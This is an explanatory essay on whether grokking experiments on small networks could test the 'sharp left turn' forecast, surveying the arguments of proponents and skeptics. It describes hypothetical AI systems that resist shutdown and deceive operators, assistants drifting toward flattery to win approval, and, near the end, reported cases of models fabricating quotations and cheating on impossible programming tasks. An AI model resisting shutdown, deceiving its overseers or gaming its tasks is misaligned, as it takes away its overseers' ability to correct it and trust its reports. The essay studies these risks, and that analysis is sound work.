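# Whether grokking experiments on small networks could change minds about the sharp left turn

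## What the sharp left turn and grokking are

The sharp left turn is a predicted failure of advanced AI in which a system's abilities spread to many new domains but its alignment does not. Alignment means how well a system pursues what its developers intend and keeps to the limits they set. Grokking is a laboratory effect in which a small neural network memorizes its training examples early but learns the general rule behind them only after much more training.

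Both ideas entered the AI safety discussion in 2022, and people soon began to compare them. The sharp left turn is a forecast about very capable machines, so it is hard to test before it happens, whereas anyone with a graphics card can make a small network grok. If the two are similar enough, experiments on small networks could give proponents or skeptics of the forecast a reason to change their minds. How similar they are depends a lot on how each term is defined, and people tend to assume both are more sudden than their definitions imply.

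### The forecast

*A central AI alignment problem* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, is the standard statement of the sharp left turn. Soares guesses that at some point a team will train an AI that works well far outside what it was trained on. It would become good enough at fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology to threaten the whole world more or less on its own, probably without having been trained for its most impressive feats. Similarly, humans reached the Moon even though evolution never selected them for rocket engineering.

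Soares also expects the good behavior that developers saw in training to turn out to be shallow at that moment, and to give way as the abilities grow. He illustrates this with an invented company, OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and simulations and finds it easy to make them pursue an objective that its staff describe in English. OpenMind trains the systems to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown. It stops them from stripmining in Minecraft, as practice for leaving the world mostly as they found it. The systems also learn to give correct answers to moral dilemmas, and the company decides that alignment was easy.

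Then one system's abilities improve rapidly. It still follows OpenMind's training not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, because that is part of thinking accurately. But its training to accept shutdown stops working, and it starts to avoid being switched off and to deceive its operators when that helps. Soares explains the difference by arguing that many kinds of training push a system toward the same accurate ways of thinking, while nothing comparably strong pushes it toward its developers' goals.

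Soares has in mind the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack. He says in a footnote that he doesn't mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly rewrites its own code to become smarter, though readers sometimes take him that way. Self-rewriting is one way to take a sharp left turn, but humans outstrip the other animals without being able to rewrite their own brains. The distinction matters for toy experiments, which train small networks on an artificial task in minutes or hours. If the forecast depended on self-rewriting code, a network that learns one table of arithmetic could hardly bear on it.

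Soares also acknowledges that ordinary good news is only weak evidence against his position. He expects AI systems to score better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, and thinks those scores will create a false sense of security. He doesn't see a language model handling moral questions as well as other questions as much evidence either way. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could watching AI pass certain thresholds of ability with no sharp left turn, though he can't say in advance exactly which thresholds. This leaves room for a small-scale experiment in which ability spreads and researchers can test whether earlier restrictions survive.

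The forecast has many critics. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) and contrasts it with the views of two skeptics. Quintin Pope denies that human evolution is evidence for the forecast, and Beren Millidge argues that alignment probably generalizes further than abilities do. The review attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much future AI systems will act on their own and how much people will supervise them.

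### Which parts of the forecast are optional

Soares's essay is mostly a summary of a position, and it runs several predictions together. In August 2022 four researchers at the AI company DeepMind pulled them apart. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, list these claims:

- **Claim 1:** Abilities generalize far. An AI system performs well in new domains that nobody optimized it for, with no tuning for each domain.
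- **Claim 1a (optional):** Abilities in different domains all generalize at the same time.
- **Claim 1b (optional):** Abilities generalize in a discrete jump, where the alternative is continuous growth.
- **Claim 2:** Alignment techniques that worked before fail during this transition.
- **Claim 3:** People can't intervene to prevent the transition, or to keep the system aligned through it.

Claim 1 is needed because no developer is going to train an AI directly to disempower humanity, so a system that could do it would have picked up the skill from something broader. Claim 2 is stronger than it may look. It means that the old techniques suit the earlier systems and that the new system needs a different kind, because it either gets its abilities in some new way or has reached a qualitatively higher level. Claim 3 can come true if people miss the transition, because it is too fast or they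 aren't paying attention, or if they notice it but still make too little progress on alignment in time.

Krakovna and colleagues label claim 1b "optional" and treat the jump as something that makes the threat worse, but the threat exists without it. Suppose that abilities spread over five years, with each year's model a bit broader than the last, while the alignment techniques slowly stop working and nobody finds replacements. Claims 1, 2 and 3 would all hold without a jump. Evidence that AI improves smoothly would therefore leave most of the forecast intact, though it would weaken claim 3 somewhat, since a slow transition gives people more time to react. Evidence of sudden jumps would not help establish whether claim 2 is true.

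Soares's wording suggests a more sudden change than the list of claims does. He describes alignment failing "in the same stroke" as abilities leap forward, and points out that the trend in what animals could do changed sharply when humans arrived. Evidence that abilities grow smoothly would therefore count more against his version than against the list. One of the four researchers later described the sharp left turn as a special case of a more widely shared view of AI risk. That view includes claims 1 and 3, doesn't require 1a or 1b, and probably requires only a weaker version of claim 2.

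### Grokking

A neural network is a long calculation whose results depend on many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, researchers give it examples with known answers, measure how far its outputs are from those answers (the loss), and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Each round of adjustment is called a step. These examples are the training set. Researchers hold back other examples as a test set, which has no influence on the weights, so the network's score on it shows whether it has learned anything that carries over to new cases.

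A network can answer every training example correctly and still fail on new ones, because it has memorized the answers without learning the rule that produced them. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) shows this in a very small network. The network takes a string of thirty ones and zeros and is trained to output whether the first three digits contain an odd number of ones. The other twenty-seven digits are irrelevant. Trained on 1,200 random strings, the network at first uses all thirty digits to fit its examples and does no better than chance on new strings. Later in training, it relies on the first three digits alone and gets the new strings right too.

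Weight decay is an extra pressure that researchers often add to training, and it shrinks the weights. In the most common kind of penalty on large weights, which Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) define in *A Survey on Grokking*, training tries to minimize this total:

loss + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

λ sets how strong the pressure is. If two solutions fit the training set equally well, the one with smaller weights has the lower total, so weight decay favors it. In grokking experiments, the solution with smaller weights is often the one that follows the general rule.

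The original result used modular arithmetic, which is arithmetic on a clock face. Five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 8 + 5 = 13 and 13 − 12 = 1. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) had a network learn several operations on a clock with 97 hours. Their best-known example is division. On this clock, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98 and 98 − 97 = 1.

The full division table has 9,312 entries. Power and colleagues picked half of them at random as the training set and kept the other half for testing. Each number was given to the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 50 comes after 49. The network had to fill in the missing entries, as in a Sudoku, using only how the symbols combined in the training entries. It was a small transformer, the design that language models also use, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, excluding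 those that encode the symbols.

The network reached close to perfect accuracy on the training half in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of learning until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to get close to perfect. Stopping the run at step 50,000 would have been reasonable, and anyone who did so would have concluded that the network could only memorize.

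This run used no weight decay, which shows that grokking can happen without it. Power and colleagues left it out to show how late generalization can begin. In their other experiments, weight decay was the most useful addition they tried. On a task about combining reorderings of five objects, it more than halved the number of examples the network needed, compared with most of the alternatives.

The result is mainly about delay, and how sudden the change is depends on the run. Published curves of the division experiment look abrupt partly because the logarithmic horizontal axis compresses the later steps. By the step counts above, the climb from almost zero to almost perfect test accuracy took roughly nine tenths of the training. Bertolotti and Cazzola describe grokking as memorization, then an apparent plateau, then a sudden rise in test accuracy. Yet in their typical example, the plateau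 lasts from about the 1,000th pass through the training set to the 4,000th, and the rise finishes somewhere between the 4,000th and the 8,000th, so the rise may well take longer than the plateau. Using grokking as a model of claim 1b therefore requires checking the shape of the curve in the particular run.

Grokking also depends on the amount of training data and on the task. Power and colleagues typically saw it when the training set was close to the smallest one from which the network could still learn the rule. With more examples, training and test accuracy rose more nearly together. Near that minimum, removing another 1 percent of the examples in the reordering task made the median wait for generalization 40 to 50 percent longer. On one of the more complicated formulas, the network never generalized within the allotted steps, even when it was trained on 95 percent of the table.

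The strength of weight decay matters in a similar way. Pearce and colleagues trained more than a thousand networks on the ones-and-zeros task and found that with too little weight decay, a network memorizes and never generalizes. With more, it groks, and with more still, it generalizes from the start. If weight decay is stronger than that, the network learns nothing. Experimenters can therefore run the same task with or without the delay. The result is also a reason not to treat grokking as the way networks generally learn.

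### Why anyone connects them

On the surface, the sharp left turn and grokking both involve a long stretch in which tests show nothing new, followed by competence on cases the system never trained on. *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, a forum post, tries to turn this similarity into a mechanism. A mesa-optimizer is a part of a trained network that plans how to reach some goal. The post describes a hypothetical AI that has memorized a huge collection of good moves for a complicated environment. A compact planner that works out the same moves would be simpler than the collection, so a pressure toward simplicity, such as weight decay, would make the AI rely more and more on the planner, possibly quite fast. Training selects the planner only for matching the good moves, so it leaves open what the planner would aim for in situations outside training. Soares fears roughly this combination of general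 competence and unsettled goals.

This is an account of what could happen, and no experiment supports it. A commenter under the post objected that grokking provides no such mechanism, because the setups that produce it differ materially from how developers train language models. The commenter still thought that grokking hints at something deeper about learning: simple, general solutions often exist, but many parts of a network have to line up before they work. This link is more modest and probably easier to defend.

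Even so, two gaps remain. One is that "generalize" means different things in the two literatures. In the division experiment, the network learned to do one task properly, and the test entries came from the same table as the training entries. Claim 1 is about a system that becomes good at very different kinds of tasks. A grokked network has not done that, so grokking resembles a sharp left turn at most in its timing.

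The other gap is that nothing in the original experiment corresponds to alignment. The closest thing is a side experiment in which Power and colleagues gave some of the training equations wrong answers taken from other equations. With up to about 1,000 of these false entries, the networks still learned the general rule nearly as well as before, and every run at some point reached 100 percent accuracy on the training set, including the false entries. A small network can evidently learn a rule along with many exceptions to it. But the false entries had no pattern that could extend to new problems, whereas the limits that developers care about are supposed to hold in cases nobody listed.

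The proposed experiment would fill this gap by training a small network on an arithmetic task until it groks the task. The network would also be trained to obey a restriction, such as never giving a certain answer. The experimenter would then check whether the restriction still holds on problems outside the training data.

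## Why proponents tie the threat to general intelligence and reflective reasoning

Whether a grokking experiment is relevant to the forecast depends on why proponents expect restrictions to fail. If restrictions fail because of how any learning system generalizes, a small network may be a reasonable place to study the failure. If they fail because an intelligent system thinks about them and works around them, a network that only does arithmetic is a poor substitute for such a system. Proponents give both reasons and don't always distinguish between them.

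### Abilities have a common core and goals do not

Rob Bensinger, who helped Soares write the 2022 essay, describes general intelligence in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics, even though evolution never selected them for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of Soares's institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* that an AI would need to generalize to tasks it wasn't trained on to do anything very large. Neural networks learn from enormous numbers of attempts, but no developer can pay for a million failed attempts at building molecular machines, and some of the failures would be lethal. So the AI has to practice on cheap, safe tasks, then apply what it learned to an expensive, dangerous one. Any alignment it has must also carry over to the dangerous task.

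A generally intelligent system's skills will extend beyond the tasks its developers want it to perform. Yudkowsky's example is that nobody can train a system to drive red cars without also making it able to drive blue ones. That seems right for driving, and probably for planning and persuasion too. But the example only shows that abilities generalize. If a system's good goals generalized equally well, there would be no sharp left turn, so proponents need a reason to think that goals generalize less well.

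Soares's reason is what he calls an "attractor well". An attractor is a state that a process reaches from many starting points, as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. An AI trained on chess, another trained on programming and a third trained on chemistry would each do better if it kept track of evidence, planned several steps ahead and noticed when a plan wasn't working. Soares thinks the three AIs learn the same lessons because a simple logical structure underlies them all, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie every fact about adding up bags of apples. A system doesn't have to get very far into the well to become formidable. Humans are not especially rigorous thinkers, but they are far better than chimpanzees at a huge range of useful things.

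The well leaves open what the system uses its abilities for, which Soares calls a free parameter. Someone who is good at planning can plan a hospital or a robbery, and getting better at planning doesn't determine which. Soares sees no second well of similar strength that would pull this parameter toward what the developers want.

In a related argument, Yudkowsky says that reality "hits back" when a system has a false belief. The system makes wrong predictions, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Training does not correct a goal in this way if the goal leads to good behavior in every case the developers check and to bad behavior elsewhere.

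*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example from current AI. Developers reward an assistant when users approve of its answers. The assistant might aim to help people, or it might aim to make them say that it helped. As long as the helpful answer is the one users approve of, both aims produce the same behavior and the same loss, so training doesn't favor either one. Yudkowsky and Soares think that current models have in practice drifted toward the second aim, and they cite models whose flattery induced psychosis in some users.

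The contrast between beliefs and goals isn't sharp, because training leaves false beliefs alone if they concern matters that never come up, and it corrects goals that cause bad behavior where developers are looking. Proponents also need to claim that corrections to a system's thinking carry over from one subject to another. Training that improves how a system weighs evidence in chemistry probably improves its thinking about history too. But when training punishes one bad action, many different goals may still fit everything the system has experienced. This is the attractor argument again, so Yudkowsky's point explains Soares's argument more than it independently supports it.

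In a follow-up the next month, Soares answered an objection he attributed to an imagined version of the researcher Vivek Hebbar. The objection was that if developers had a perfect measure of what they wanted, every training step would teach the system a little about how to succeed and a little about what to succeed at, so ability and alignment would rise together. Soares replied that this assumes all of the system's abilities come from training steps. Much of what modern people can do is in their culture and textbooks, and very little is in their genes. He expects AI systems to "snowball" in a similar way, gaining abilities from their own activity while nothing improves their goals.

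### What proponents take from human evolution

Proponents see human evolution as the one case in which a blind selection process has already produced general intelligence. Natural selection favored whatever increased inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of an animal's genes that it and its relatives pass on. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. They couldn't have done either for the sake of their genes, because they had no concept of a gene.

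Humans eventually came to understand genetic fitness. Soares argues that if alignment had generalized along with ability, people would now use their understanding of genetics to serve the aim that selection had "trained" them on, but they invented condoms instead. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), he proposes a test in which someone offers to kill you now and replace you with an entity that uses your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Anyone who cared about genetic fitness for its own sake should be delighted by the offer, but hardly anybody would accept it.

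Taste is the simplest example of how the gap opened. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it was easier for evolution to link a pleasant feeling to sugar than to build in a concept of nutrition. This shortcut made no difference as long as sweet food was usually nutritious. Then people learned to make food much sweeter than anything their ancestors ate, and their liking for sugar started to damage their health.

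Yudkowsky puts a lot of weight on timing. By his rough dates, humans invented farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, and their behavior still hadn't diverged from what selection favored. Contraception and much other technology arrived in a burst near the end. Around the same time, people began to reflect on themselves much more, and many of the conditions that had kept their behavior in line with genetic fitness disappeared. If this is a good guide, an AI could reason generally for some time and still look well aligned. A test run just after its abilities generalize would come too early to show whether it stays that way. The same problem would apply to testing a small network soon after it groks.

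This is a single case, and it is only as strong as the analogy between natural selection and neural network training, which critics dispute. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, for instance, compares training to animal breeding instead.

### How a system can change its own situation

One of those critics, Steven Byrnes, agrees with much of the conclusion. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also works on neuroscience, reviewed the debate in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (January 2025). He thinks the usual comparison matches up the wrong things. In his view, training an AI resembles one person's learning over a lifetime, and the genome, which evolution shaped, corresponds to the code that programmers write before training starts.

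Byrnes rebuilds the case around three ingredients of progress: generating new ideas, selecting the ones that work, and accumulating results so that each idea can build on earlier ones. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with only pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though they received no new data, because they had ideas, threw out the ones that didn't hold together, and built on the rest. Selection can rely on experiments or on trained judgment about what makes sense, and in most fields people use both.

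A species or a machine that does all three can change its own circumstances, which can cause a distribution shift, meaning that it meets cases unlike those it learned from. An animal usually faces such a shift because the climate changes or a new predator arrives. Humans caused most of theirs by inventing things like ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Their ability to work things out survived these changes because the scientific method works as well on modern biotechnology as it did on seventeenth-century physics. Experiments can show that a theory is false, but Byrnes sees no comparable test that shows a goal is bad, so he doesn't see why alignment would survive in the same way.

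In place of evolution, he imagines a demigod called Ev, a competent designer who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. Ev gives them a dislike of pain and a taste for sugar, tests them in Africa at that time and is satisfied with how they behave. When she returns in 2025, she is surprised despite her testing. Some people now take Ozempic because they don't like the hunger she gave them, and others take Adderall because they don't like how their attention works.

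The story supports a weaker conclusion than the one Soares draws from evolution. Byrnes says that whether Ev would be pleased or horrified depends on what she wanted, which readers can make up. She also left humans alone for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch their systems. The story shows that designers should expect surprises from a system that keeps inventing new options, but showing that the surprises would be catastrophic takes a further argument. Byrnes does think they would be. In *Foom & Doom 2*, from June 2025, he argues that without a conceptual breakthrough, the kind of AI he expects will pursue its goals with no concern for whether people live or die.

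Byrnes expects the change to be "more gradual than literally a single run" of training, and he allows perhaps a couple of years for it. That fits the DeepMind researchers' decision to treat a sudden jump as optional. In early 2025 Byrnes also thought that no publicly available model combined the three ingredients to any significant degree, though later models may well do so.

On this account, the threat depends on whether a system can keep producing new situations for itself. A network that groks modular division goes from poor to excellent performance on a fixed table of problems, so a restriction on its behavior doesn't have to cover new options unless the experimenter adds them.

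### What reflective reasoning adds

The argument so far does not require an AI to think about its restrictions, but Soares believes that a capable system eventually would, and that most restrictions would then fail. He writes that they get "steamrolled", as a child's arithmetic mistakes do once the child understands how numbers work.

Yudkowsky compares training an AI to accept shutdown to taking a system that has worked out the general laws of arithmetic and training it to answer, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. This is close to the proposed experiment. He grants that the training might work on problems like those in the training set, but he expects it to fail on problems far outside it. For 222 + 222 + 1, the system gets 556 if it applies the exception first, but 222 + 223 = 445 if it adds the last two numbers first. To keep the exception, it has to isolate it from the general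 rules it has learned. Power and colleagues' networks did learn false entries, but this is not a counterexample, because all of those entries were in the training set.

In arithmetic, the exception conflicts with the other answers, while the restriction that worries proponents conflicts with what the system is trying to do. When OpenMind first trains a system to accept removal from a game, the system loses nothing it understands by being removed. Later it has aims beyond the game and can work out that it won't achieve them if it is switched off, so the same trained habit now conflicts with its aims. The training against wishful thinking creates no such conflict, since accurate beliefs help with almost any aim.

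The fullest account of how a system might get to this point is *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk and disagrees with Soares about this. Soares reviewed it and broadly endorsed its description of his views. They consider a language model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, that has learned to predict text so well that it can predict what a researcher called Alice would do next. Developers then give it a small amount of extra training, about ten rounds, to make it act exactly as Alice would. Karnofsky chose this plan because it looks safe, and both agree that a completely faithful copy of Alice would be safe.

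Soares thinks a model imitating Alice goes wrong when her work reaches a problem that nobody has faced before. Say she has finished decoding every neuron in some AI and has to figure out how they fit together. A model that has learned only her surface habits might decode the first neuron again, or write at length without making progress. To do what she would do next, it needs more general habits, such as removing obstacles, keeping its options open and stepping back to ask what the work is for. Those habits are useful for nearly any goal, including bad ones.

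A researcher who steps back and reflects on what she is trying to do may change her plan for the week, or she may decide that she has cared about the wrong thing for years. Soares doubts that a system can learn to rethink its plans without also learning to rethink its values. He means the kind of rethinking that an independent-minded person does. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also describes it. People sometimes ask whether they have the right values and try to change how they feel. Developers need a specific reason to expect an answer they would like when an AI asks what it really wants.

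Soares argues that the model wouldn't copy Alice's decency along with her resourcefulness, partly because human writing shows people getting around obstacles in all sorts of situations but has far fewer cases that reveal how deep someone's restraint goes. Even if Alice secretly wanted to turn the world into paper clips, she wouldn't murder strangers for their money, because that would be a poor way to do it. The model can therefore predict her behavior well without having learned why she behaves decently. Later on, the model will notice and correct small errors in its resourcefulness because they keep it from making progress, but its work won't reveal similar errors in its restraint. And since restraint gets in the way of most goals, finding a loophole in it is nearly always useful.

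Soares extends this to deception in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), where he argues that an AI can deceive people without having a deceptive trait that developers could find and remove. If deceiving people would help it reach its objectives, a system that is good at exploiting helpful facts will tend to exploit this one too, through a combination of thoughts that each look harmless.

This part of the case has the least evidence. Soares was about 85 percent confident in it. He based his confidence on an imaginary game in which he proposes ways for the AI to go wrong and an opponent names training data that would have prevented them, though he admitted that players would struggle to agree on who had won. Karnofsky thinks an AI could do excellent alignment research without much reflection, and that a realistic amount of training might be enough to stop it from doing obviously terrible things. Byrnes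 isn't sure that he accepts Soares's argument about reflection, and he would want to know how the AI was built before forming a strong opinion.

### What a small network leaves out

A network trained on modular arithmetic has almost none of what this story requires. It has no aims beyond computing the answer, and arguably no aims at all. It has no model of its own situation, so it doesn't represent that someone has imposed a restriction or is running a test. It also has no reason to resist a restriction, since it loses nothing by leaving out the answer 7 if the experimenter forbids it.

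A toy network doesn't weigh a restriction against its aims, so proponents have a good reason to discount its results either way. If the restriction holds on new problems, they can answer that it was never under any pressure. If it fails, the cause must be something other than such weighing, perhaps too few examples of the restriction in training. A proponent who dismisses a reassuring result on these grounds can't count an alarming one as confirmation.

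Yudkowsky's more general worry about small-scale tests is that some problems will first appear only when an AI can really expect to defeat the people in charge of it. Researchers could stage an imitation of that situation in a toy setting and train the bad behavior away, but he expects this to produce local patches that a much more capable system would break. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, also from the book's supplement, applies the point to all work on weaker systems. Alignment has to carry over from the time when an AI can't kill its makers to the time when it can, and nobody can test it thoroughly under the later conditions. Yudkowsky still says it helps to bring a problem about early if researchers have guessed the right problem, produced it in the right form and found a solution that still works later, but he thinks that is a lot to get right.

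Much of a good reply to this comes from the proponents' own examples. A restriction can fail in two ways. The system may recognize that the restriction applies and override it, or it may have learned something narrower than the developers intended, which doesn't cover the new case. Only overriding takes reflective reasoning. In a footnote to their discussion of squirrels, Yudkowsky and Soares mention studies of beavers, which plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that engineers have made silent. The beavers' behavior matched the need for repairs in the conditions where it evolved and stopped matching when the conditions changed, without any beaver weighing the costs of dam repair.

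Soares's attractor argument, in its most basic form, works the same way. Training finds the general structure of a skill because that structure is simple and keeps being useful, but it may find only a rough substitute for a restriction learned alongside it. This is a claim about learning, so it should apply even to systems that can't reflect. An experimenter could test it in a small network by checking whether a rule and a restriction learned together generalize equally far.

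Proponents could object to the choice of restriction. "Never answer 7" is about as simple as a rule can be, and probably simpler than modular division, so a network might well learn it in full generality. Yudkowsky claims that what people want from an AI can't be reduced to anything so simple. An experimenter could instead choose a complicated restriction with many exceptions, but then it would be no surprise if the network learned the arithmetic better than the restriction. Either way, the result would depend partly on how simple the experimenter made the restriction, and modular arithmetic can't show how simple human wishes are.

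## Why skeptics expect gradual progress and alignment that keeps up

Skeptics of the sharp left turn don't expect AI abilities to leap far ahead of the earlier trend, and they don't expect alignment to fall behind as abilities spread. Optimists often hold both views, so people tend to argue about them together. But the two views rest on different arguments, and an experiment that bears on one may be irrelevant to the other.

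### Pope's explanation of the human leap

The best-known case against jumps is Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The essay won a $50,000 first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

Pope accepts that human abilities increased suddenly, but he thinks the cause was peculiar to evolution. In other species, most of what each generation learns is lost when it dies. Only genes carry over, and selection changes them slowly. Human culture lets each generation pass some of its learning to the next.

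Pope roughly estimates that if a brain makes two small adjustments per second, it makes about 1.2 billion of them in a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the genes once. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. For most of the history of life, nearly all learning took place in brains that died without passing it on. Once a species found a way to pass it on, a huge speedup was bound to follow, even without a sudden improvement in brains.

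AI training has no comparable waste to recover. Developers spend most of their computing power on training one large model, and the model keeps what it learns. The closest parallel to evolution is research in which an outer training process shapes an inner one that learns each task. Pope mentions a well-known method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner process as in the outer one. That ratio is far below a billion, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process.

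Developers do discard earlier training, because they train each new model from scratch. Pope answers that each leading model uses several times as much computation as the one before. If the factor were ten, all the earlier models together would have used about 11 percent as much as the newest one, so recovering their training would be a modest gain.

Pope compares evolution to EVO-Inc., an imaginary car maker whose cars sometimes explode because it used landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers can learn almost nothing about their own cars from those explosions. He thinks AI developers can learn about as little from the human leap, because they would have to do something equally strange to repeat it. They would have to build a learner inside their training process, give it billions of times more computation than the process that shapes it, and then let it run unsupervised.

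Pope also rejects the lesson that proponents draw from contraception and junk food. Proponents treat humans as a system that behaved well in the environment where it was trained and then went wrong in a new one. But people keep learning from their surroundings all their lives. On Pope's view, an ancient hunter and a modern office worker are more like two systems with the same design and different training data, so their different behavior doesn't show what happens when one trained system meets new conditions.

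If this is right, the human case no longer counts as evidence for a jump, though it isn't evidence against one either. Pope allows two routes to very fast progress. AI systems could do AI research, and progress would speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than human researchers do. They could also seek out new training data. For instance, an AI trying to improve at bioengineering might run a rapid cycle of experiments and learn from the results much faster than human scientists can.

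Pope expects either route to be less abrupt than the human leap, because neither would suddenly introduce a learner many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also expects the gains to be less general. Humans became good at many things by gathering experience of them over generations, and he thinks an AI will have trouble becoming competent in a new field without data from it.

### What Byrnes thinks Pope leaves out

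Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. But he argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that Pope explains only how people pass ideas on, not how they judge which ideas are good or build on the ones that survive. Language models already take in human ideas in bulk, so on Pope's account the step that other animals never took has already happened. Byrnes thinks a system that passes ideas on without judging them fills up with nonsense unless a person sorts through the results.

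Byrnes reads Pope's bioengineering example as treating new experimental data as the bottleneck, which would let people estimate how far an AI had got beyond human knowledge by counting its experiments. He calls this "complete nonsense". He argues that in every field, some researchers make far more progress than others from the same amount of measurement. Often the data are already in published papers but nobody has analyzed them well, which he says happens all the time in his own neuroscience work. An AI with good judgment could therefore get far beyond human knowledge without running many experiments.

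He also denies that the human leap was a one-time event. Ev, his imaginary designer of humans, would be even more surprised if she came back after another 100,000 years. Pope could probably accept that, because the release he describes permanently sped up progress. Their disagreement is about whether AI still has such a transition ahead of it.

A reader who commented on the review expected no sharp left turn, or at least plenty of warning before one. He cited an estimate by Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, that the computation needed to train a model rises as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. By that estimate, doubling the accuracy takes about a million times as much computation (2²⁰), so larger computers alone will produce only slow gains. And if each model is only slightly better than the last, methods that align one will probably work on the next.

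Byrnes replied that humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with roughly the same brains, without anyone upgrading them. The language models of early 2025 were improving because people kept giving them more data and better training. A curve of performance against computation shows how much models improve as developers add computation, but it is little evidence about a system that can keep learning by itself. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he doubts that language models can become such a system by training on their own conclusions, because they would lock in their mistakes and get worse over time.

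Byrnes's reply weakens Pope's case. If judging and building on ideas matter as much as passing them on, the arrival of language models doesn't mean the big change has already happened. But his reply doesn't restore the case for a sudden jump, since Byrnes himself would bet on a transition that takes longer than one training run. He and Pope may not disagree much about speed.

### Why judging may be easier than doing

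Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues that alignment probably won't lag behind capabilities. It starts from an offhand remark in a technical paper about reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to score well with the second. The paper remarked that reward models usually generalize better than the models they help to train. Millidge realized that this suggests the opposite of what proponents of the sharp left turn believe.

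He argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so an AI's grasp of what people want should extend beyond what it can do. Byrnes gives the example of a super-plague, which he is certainly against making even though he has no idea how to make one. If developers can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things nobody knows how to do yet.

Millidge offers five reasons:

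- Reward models are often small additions to a large model, sometimes a single layer, and they work well without much effort. Language models also judge ethical questions about as well as people do, because human writing is full of such judgments.
- An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad, and will usually do fine. Uncertainty about how to achieve something is harder to deal with, because the AI has to explore and guard against surprises in the right way.
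- Checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one, and many results in the theory of computation have this form.
- People rarely get into trouble by mistaking a bad outcome for a good one. More often they don't know what they want or can't get it.
- Young children know what they want, even in situations that are new to them, long before they are any good at getting it.

These reasons vary in strength. A reward model can be small because it relies on a large model to do most of the text processing, so its size doesn't show that judging is easy from scratch. The comparison with proofs works best where there is an exact standard to check against, and there isn't one for whether a new kind of society would be good to live in. The point about caution seems stronger, because an AI that leaves unfamiliar options alone doesn't need to understand every new option to avoid disaster, though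 it gives up some benefits.

Millidge acknowledges that people still have to decide whose values an AI should have, and says he doesn't fully understand how to instill values in a system that acts partly from trained habit. He also warns that a reward model can have blind spots, so a much more powerful model trained directly against it, with nothing to restrain the process, may find bad answers that score well.

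The main objection is that knowing what people want is different from wanting it too. Proponents already expect a very capable AI to understand human values, since understanding people is one of the abilities they think will generalize. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* argues that training's preference for simple solutions helps intelligent behavior carry over to new situations more than it helps aligned behavior. On this view, the main problem isn't AI systems misunderstanding what their supervisors want. Millidge's five reasons mostly concern understanding, so they don't settle whether an AI will act on what it understands.

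If judging work is easier than doing it in most fields, as Millidge believes, alignment looks easier, but rapid growth in ability also becomes more likely, which weakens the doubt about jumps. Pope, whom Byrnes quotes, says that an AI can improve on its own in a field only if it is better at judging its work than at producing good work. It can then produce many attempts, score them and train on the best. If Millidge is right, AI systems have what they need to do this in most fields.

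### Alignment by default

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the AI safety organizations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, based his optimism on how existing models behave. In late 2025 he published *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, which argues that AI systems are already learning to do what their developers intend. As developers train them harder and they get smarter, he argued, the main change in their behavior is that they follow those intentions better. He described the models as nice and somewhat naive.

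He thinks this happens because models learn about good and bad from the human writing they first train on, and later training easily pushes them toward the good. Developers can then use each aligned model to help supervise the next. He says he isn't fully convinced but thinks current tools will probably be enough.

Garriga-Alonso considers the objection that models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He answers that the models write out much of their reasoning and aren't yet good at hiding schemes in it. Their training data include many stories about AI systems seizing power, yet he knew of no model whose reasoning showed a plan to do so. He asks why such thoughts would suddenly appear later.

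Many commenters disagreed, some of them about the facts. One said that models lied to him every day. He had asked a model for quotations from a scanned document that it couldn't read, and it made some up. Garriga-Alonso attributed this mostly to unreliability, but conceded that it shifted his view a little. Another commenter cited Anthropic's own report that its model Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35 percent of the time, even when instructed to report the problem.

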